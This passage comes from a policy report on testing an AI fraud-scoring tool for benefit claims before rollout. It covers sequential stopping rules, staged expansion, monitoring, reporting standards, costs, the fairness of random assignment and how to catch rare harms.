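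On average, the test takes roughly 150 cases whether the true rate is 1% or 3%. A fixed-sample test with the same chances of error would need about 260. The larger advantage is that fewer people are harmed. A tool with a 3% rate would wrongly stop about 18 people's payments over the whole pilot, but the running score would typically halt it after four or five. Once a tool passes, the agency starts a new running score for wrong stops in case something changes. The pilot still runs for its full three months because the other measures need the cases.

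Researchers often accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real effect, but here that would make the test less likely to halt a good tool than to miss one that harms claimants. The agency could swap the two figures. It would then halt the pilot at 1.56, which two wrong stops within the first 33 cases would reach, and let it continue at −2.77, which would take 136 harmless cases in a row. A good tool would have a one-in-five chance of failing the test. For decisions that can leave people without food or rent, the stricter version is probably better, provided that a halt leads to an investigation rather than automatic cancellation.

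Rarer harms need far more cases:

| Tolerable and unacceptable rates | Harmless case subtracts | Harmless cases in a row needed to continue | Average number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 3% | 0.0204 | 77 | 150 |
| 0.1% and 0.3% | 0.0020 | 778 | 1,500 |
| 0.01% and 0.03% | 0.0002 | 7,790 | 15,000 |

The agency's limits for stops lasting over four weeks are 0.1% and 0.3%. The pilot's 610 flagged claims are too few to complete the test against those limits, even if nothing goes wrong, so the running score carries over into the next step.

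The method works only if the agency counts cases honestly, without treating a claim as harmless while its outcome is unknown. The agency should also count claims in the order the system flagged them, because those that finish first may be unusual. Early results made HMRC's travel data look worse than they were, but in another system the easy cases might finish first and make that system look safe.

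### Expanding in stages

After the pilot, the agency extends the score to 20 offices for two months, then to 30 for another two, and finally to all 40. It draws the order by lot. In medicine, researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. Every office eventually uses the score, and the offices still waiting act as a comparison group. If late payments rise in offices that have just started using the score and not in the others, the score is the likely cause. If they rise everywhere, the cause could be something else, such as a change in the benefit rules.

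The 20 offices produce about 675 flagged claims a month. If the pilot caused no stops lasting over four weeks, the agency needs another 168 harmless cases to complete that test. Collecting them takes about a week, followed by a four-week wait for outcomes. If the pilot caused one such stop, the agency needs about 1,330 flagged claims in all and reaches that number early in the second month. The agency can't expand to 30 offices until the running score reaches −1.56.

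Expanding in stages also shows whether the process still works with newly trained staff and ordinary caseloads. If one office has four wrong stops and the others have hardly any, the board can suspend the score at that office and investigate while the others keep using it.

A tool that passes every stage still needs monitoring. Each month, the agency has specialists check a random sample of 50 unflagged claims and 50 stopped payments, and it reports the results to the board. Monitoring can mislead, however. In hospitals, a successful tool can appear to get worse because staff act on its warnings and prevent the outcomes it predicted, according to one of the studies that El Arab and colleagues reviewed. Retraining the tool on those results could do harm. The random checks reduce this problem because they don't depend on what the score flagged.

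### Retests and publication

When the supplier changes the model, the agency runs both versions on the 1,200 closed claims and on a month of new claims in shadow mode. The specialists need to check only the claims that the two versions treat differently. If the versions disagree on 100 of the month's 10,000 claims, the check costs about £10,000, at £100 per claim. If the new version performs worse than the piloted one, the agency returns to an earlier stage of the rollout.

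The agency publishes its limits before the seeded tests begin, and the results within two months after each step ends. It reports the number of cases behind each percentage, every wrong stop and the board's decisions. Fraudsters could exploit some details, such as the exact threshold, so the agency gives those only to the board. Departments can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment, so the board decides what to withhold.

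*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items for AI to CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials in medicine. Researchers should state which version of the algorithm they used, how they handled poor or missing data, what part people played, and how they looked for errors, or why they didn't analyse them. The original checklist already covered harms and stopping rules. Nearly all of this would apply to a benefits pilot without changes.

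Publishing a checklist doesn't guarantee that people will follow it. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI*, examined 65 trials published after the checklist came out. The typical trial met 90% of the requirements, but only 20% of trial reports included the algorithm's version and only 31% gave the location of the full protocol. These are two of the most important items in government, because readers need them to check whether the system in use is the one the department tested and whether officials changed the measures afterwards. Only three of the 52 journals required or recommended the checklist. A finance ministry could enforce it by refusing to fund a rollout until the department has published a completed checklist.

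### Where the comparison with medicine fails

The protocol gives outsiders control over the definition of a wrong stop and the decision to halt because a benefits agency and a claimant may have conflicting interests. When an honest person gives up a payment, the agency's budget improves. Patients and doctors normally want the same thing, and although hospitals can also have financial interests, they have no similar reason to welcome an unnecessary operation on a healthy patient.

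Patients can usually refuse to take part in a trial. If claimants could refuse a fraud check, those with something to hide would do so, and the pilot would no longer represent the people the agency will score. Fraudsters also adapt to avoid detection, which doesn't happen with a kidney ultrasound. A fraud score that passes every test may therefore become less accurate as people learn what triggers it.

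A drug company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, but in government the department that wants an AI tool often decides whether to use it. If governments copied medicine's trial designs without some equivalent of the regulator, a department could still scale up a tool that had failed its trial.

Medical AI doesn't always meet medicine's standards either. According to *Transforming sepsis management*, prospective clinical trials support fewer than 10% of the AI devices approved in the United States. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device for ophthalmic image analysis* lists eye-scanning products whose strongest published evidence is a silent trial or a study of old data, and one with no published evidence. Governments should copy the best trials of medical AI rather than how products typically reach the market.

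### What the protocol costs

In the worked example, each specialist check costs £100. The "Staff and board" row covers a team of three and the monitoring board.

| Step | Cases | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing harms and fixing limits | – | 1 month | £20,000 |
| Seeded tests | 1,200 closed claims | 2 months | £120,000 |
| Shadow run | 20,000 claims, 1,200 of them checked | 3 months | £120,000 |
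| Live pilot | 9,000 claims in two groups, about 285 stops checked | 4 months | £30,000 |
| Staged expansion | About 3,400 flagged claims, 1,000 stops checked | 4 months | £100,000 |
| Staff and board | – | Throughout | £260,000 |
| Total | | 14 months | £650,000 |

The delay costs more than the tests do. If an incorrect claim is worth £1,500 on average, using the score at full scale would save an extra £300,000 a month. An agency that follows the protocol gives up the equivalent of about eight months of full use, or £2.4 million, compared with one that runs a three-month pilot and then expands everywhere. A department that expects large savings will feel pressure to expand sooner, and the protocol's supporters should acknowledge this cost.

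Delay can also harm claimants. The current process wrongly stops 20 people's payments a month, and a score with a 1% rate would wrongly stop 13 or 14, so an eight-month delay would mean about 50 additional wrong stops. A score with a 3% rate, however, would cause about 20 more wrong stops a month than the current process, or nearly 250 in a year if nobody noticed. Leaving aside the money and the few people a failed pilot would harm, the protocol prevents more wrong stops than it causes if at least one in six such tools is that bad. That proportion doesn't seem unlikely given the record of the systems described earlier, though nobody knows the true figure.

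If the current process were much worse, with caseworkers wrongly stopping 50 payments a month, even the score with a 3% rate would be an improvement, and a long delay would be hard to defend. The agency could then start the live pilot as soon as the shadow run confirmed the difference, and expand it faster. It would still need the stopping rule, because the shadow run can't show how staff will use the score.

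An agency can also save money without weakening the tests much. The steps that need no live cases come first, so a bad tool usually fails before the agency pays for a live pilot. *AI as an intervention* recommends the same order for medical AI, partly because randomised trials are expensive. Agencies that use similar tools could share a set of closed cases, although each would still need its own shadow run.

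### Whether it is fair to assign people at random

An agency can fairly use a lottery to decide who faces an algorithm, though some people object to this. Every claimant in the live pilot already faces a fraud check of some kind, and the agency doesn't know whether people will fare better under the score or the caseworkers. If it knew, it would have no reason to run the pilot. Everyone keeps the same right to appeal, and nobody loses a payment because of the draw alone. Choosing the pilot offices by convenience would expose people to the same risk and produce worse evidence.

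The objection is stronger when one option is clearly better. *Transforming sepsis management* raises this problem for software that predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection, since a hidden alert might have helped a patient. The same problem arises during a shadow run of a child protection score. If a child's score is extremely high and the social worker hasn't noticed any danger, few people would want the researchers to stay silent. An experienced social worker outside the study could review the highest scores and warn the team where necessary. This would make the comparison slightly less clean, but protecting a child is more important.

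The agency should ask an ethics committee to review the plan, as the government's guidance recommends, and tell claimants about the pilot. It should also keep paying people during investigations. If the agency isn't willing to explain the random draw publicly, it should reconsider whether the risks to claimants are acceptable.

### Harms too rare for any pilot

Some faults will go undetected at every step. Suppose a combination of circumstances, such as a recent adoption and a change of surname, causes the agency to wrongly stop payments in one in 100,000 flagged claims. By the rule of three, the agency would need about 300,000 flagged claims for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. At full scale the score flags 16,200 claims a year, so this would take more than 18 years.

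Drug regulators face the same problem. A trial of 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one in 50,000, so regulators collect reports from doctors and patients for as long as a medicine is on sale. A benefits agency can do something similar if it makes complaining easy. Suppose a rare fault wrongs three people. If each has a one-in-five chance of appealing, the chance that the agency hears from none of them is 51%, but it falls below 1% if each has a four-in-five chance. An agency may therefore detect more rare faults by printing a phone number on its decision letters, answered by someone who can restore the payment, than by running a larger pilot.

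Someone also has to look for patterns in the complaints. One mistaken stop after an adoption looks like an isolated error, but a second should prompt a search for other claimants in the same position. To make this possible, the agency records which version of the score flagged each claim and why, and gives the board every successful appeal.

The agency can limit the damage from faults it doesn't know about by making decisions easy to reverse. At a 1% rate, the score would lead to 162 wrong stops a year. If an appeal takes 50 weeks, those people lose a total of 8,100 weeks of payments. If everyone complains immediately and the agency restores payments within a week of a complaint, they lose at most 162 weeks. To get the same reduction through accuracy alone, the agency would have to prevent 98% of its wrong stops.

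Some decisions cause harm that can't be reversed, such as when someone loses their tenancy because their payments stopped, or is sent back to a country where they face torture. In these cases, the agency should postpone the irreversible step until an independent person has decided the case from the full evidence and the claimant has had time to appeal. If it can't do that, and the tool's rarest errors could be catastrophic, a successful pilot isn't enough to justify using the tool.

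### A shorter version for low-risk tools

Software that drafts meeting invitations doesn't need fourteen months of testing. A shorter version of the protocol is enough if an error can't affect anyone's money, liberty, immigration status or family, and if the user can easily spot and correct mistakes.

The team first spends an hour listing what could go wrong and writes down the worst error it would tolerate. It then tries the tool on 60 ordinary pieces of work, and someone other than the tool's developer compares each result with the source. If no result contains a serious error, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 5%. The team publishes a one-page summary, records the version, and repeats the check after any major update. This should take a few weeks and cost a few thousand pounds, mostly in staff time.

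The risk is that people start using the tool for something more serious. Software that summarises internal reports can also summarise an asylum interview, and West Midlands Police used a general office assistant while preparing advice on whether to ban football fans. The summary should say which uses the team tested. Every six months, a manager looks at a sample of what staff have asked the tool to do, and any use that concerns a decision about a particular person needs the full protocol.
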